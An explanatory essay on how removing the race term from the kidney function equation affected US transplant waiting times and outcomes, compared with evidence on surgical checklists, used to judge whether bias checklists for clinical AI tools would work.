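Researchers have tracked how correcting one much simpler algorithm affected patients' treatment. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In 1999 researchers published an equation that also raised the estimate for every Black patient, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the increase was 21%, and that later equations used 16% or 8%. They call the claim about muscle a misconception with no evidence behind it.

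In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. Waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor. If the equation gave a Black patient 18 without the race term, the term's 16% increase raised the estimate to 20.9, and the patient had to become sicker before starting to accumulate waiting time.

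Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that these patients would have reached the threshold sooner if their kidney function had been estimated without the race term. The usual estimates also matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so removing race could correct a one-sided error without making the estimates precise.

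The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based estimates in its waiting-list rules from 27 July 2022. From 5 January 2023, it also required every kidney transplant programme to inform its patients, find those whom the old equation had held back, apply for their missing waiting time and confirm that it had finished, all within a year.

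Under the rules in OPTN (2025), patients qualify if they are registered as Black or African American and have a past result above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. The correction has to use race too, because a programme needs to know whose results the equation raised.

### What happened to transplants and deaths?

Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the first change with the two years after it. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, which is about 980 more transplants than they would have had at the old share. The proportion of Black recipients who got a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

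| Group | Deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, before | After | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.35 | 5.17 |
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.14 | 4.27 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.01 | 4.47 |

From the year before the change to the year after, the share of patients who received a transplant within a year rose by about three percentage points for Black patients, but also for Asian patients, whose estimates the old equation had not raised. The change in policy therefore may not explain the whole increase. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 17% for Black patients, 19% for White patients and 29% for Hispanic patients, which gives no sign of a separate benefit for Black patients. Li acknowledges that the policy may not explain the fall. The earlier period also included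 the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably raised death rates in every group.

Khazanchi and colleagues used a stronger design to study the second change. They tested whether transplant rates for Black candidates jumped above the existing trend in January 2023, and whether rates for other candidates did the same. According to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), the study covered 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 of them had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. For everyone else, the change was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant.

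This is good evidence that the correction led to more transplants for Black patients, although the ban on race-based estimates six months earlier may have contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the patients who received extra time had a transplant during the study. The correction did not cause all of these transplants, because many of the patients would have reached the top of the list anyway.

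After the initial jump, the rate for Black patients declined by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund suggests that the gains flattened because the policy made up for past harm, which it could do only once. But the rate for other patients declined at the same pace, so the cause may have been something that affected everyone. If the effect of the extra time had been wearing off, the rate for Black patients should have declined faster.

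According to a commentary published with the study, the results suggested that better access for Black patients had not harmed anyone else. Growth in the total number of transplants made such harm easier to avoid. But each kidney can go to only one patient, so some people probably waited longer than they would have under the old order. The policy can still be justified, because those people had been ahead in the queue partly as a result of an error.

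### Who missed out on the correction?

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received extra time. Some had never qualified, for instance because doctors discovered their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Others may have qualified but had no proof.

At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 patients whom the national system had identified as possible candidates. Only 109 gained time, a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. The hospital could not find a suitable test result for another 104. By the time staff reviewed their cases, 26 patients had left the list, 26 had already had a transplant and nine had died. Staff searched the records by hand and often could not get results from other clinics and laboratories.

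A separate analysis by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that 32% of Black patients' listings received extra time, and that the share varied between transplant centres. Schold says in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) that some centres may have been better at finding old results, and that patients with better access to care probably had more results to find. A correction meant to make the list fairer may therefore have helped Black patients with the worst access to care least. Missing data causes the same problem in models, and the centres could not solve it by searching for old results.

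The extra time probably saved lives, because people who get a kidney transplant generally live longer than similar patients who stay on dialysis. Obayemi and colleagues write that it undoubtedly did, but their study had no comparison group, and by July 2024 only 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Mass General Brigham, one of the institutions behind the national study, says in its statement *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* that longer-term outcomes still need research.

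The kidney policy is evidence that changing an algorithm can change care, but it provides little evidence that a checklist would lead to such a change. The race term was printed in the equation, so no checklist was needed to find it. The difficult part was agreeing to remove it, and a national body then made the change compulsory. The estimate also affects care unusually directly, because a result of 20 starts a patient's waiting time whatever a doctor thinks of it. Most clinical AI only provides advice, so a similar correction to a sepsis alert would probably have a weaker effect.

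### Lessons from the surgical checklist

The best-studied checklist in medicine is the World Health Organization's list of 19 checks for surgical teams. Staff read it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The checks include confirming the patient's identity and making sure antibiotics were given on time.

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported a before-and-after study in eight hospitals around the world, with 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. An intermediate measure, the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six basic safety measures, rose from 34% to 57%.

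Ontario later required its hospitals to report whether they used a surgical checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared deaths after surgery at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted one, with more than 100,000 operations before and a similar number after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that chance could explain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything like the halving in the first study.

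Researchers have offered several explanations. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but nobody checked whether teams were discussing the items or just ticking them. Many had little training or time to adapt the list. Ontario's patients were also already at lower risk, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The 2009 study may have overstated the benefit, because it had no control group and staff knew that researchers were watching them.

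A 2015 Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues suggests that introducing a checklist carefully matters. Surgical departments in two hospitals started using the checklist in random order, with training. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison with bias checklists holds best for how people use them. A hospital required to complete a form can do so without changing anything else, and the completion rate won't show whether anything changed. Ontario's experience is a good reason to doubt that compulsory bias checklists would work unless someone checked what teams did with the answers.

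The two kinds of checklist are very different in other ways. Many items on a surgical checklist are actions that staff already know how to take and that can help the patient having surgery. A bias checklist may reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix, and the patients who would benefit from a fix may not arrive for months. The effect of a bias checklist is also harder to measure, because the benefit may be confined to a small group. But a single correction to a model applies to every patient it scores, while a surgical team has to repeat its checks at every operation.

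### Can a checklist do harm?

A completed checklist may reassure people when it shouldn't. Managers may stop looking for gaps, and clinicians may trust an approved tool more than they should. Without a checklist, many hospitals might rely on average accuracy instead, but a checklist provides better evidence than that only if it leads to real tests. A hospital can reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing the results for each patient group with the checklist, including groups that were too small to judge.

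Checklists also take time away from other work. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* warns that documentation and audits can shift administrative work back to clinicians when hospitals introduce them unevenly and automate little of the process. The kidney policy shows that this extra work can itself create unfairness. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some transplant centres may have had more resources than others to search old records. If so, a patient's chance of getting the missing time depended partly on the centre's resources.

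Cheaper tools can help with part of this. Ruffle and colleagues released Fairboard, a free dashboard for people who can't program. It compares groups and produces charts and a report, but it is designed for brain imaging. Mackin and colleagues published a playbook for hospitals with few resources, based on their work in New York. But software can't supply missing records of patients' ethnicity or a trustworthy label, and gathering these is often the expensive part.

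The most serious objection is that checks delay useful tools. Suppose a sepsis alert would prevent 12 deaths a year, and a checklist delays it by three months. Three patients would die whom the alert would have saved. The hospital would make up for those deaths only if the checks improved the alert. A version that prevented 14 deaths a year would do so after 18 months of use, because it would prevent two more deaths a year than the original.

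This calculation assumes that the alert works. If it performed as badly as the early version of Epic's sepsis model, few patients would die because of the delay, and the checks might stop the hospital from using a poor tool. The hospital can't know in advance whether the alert works, but it can shorten the delay by running the alert silently while staff answer the questions. It could also launch the alert first for patients in whom it has proved accurate, as long as it sets a date for finishing the tests in everyone else, since the patients with the least data would otherwise wait longest.
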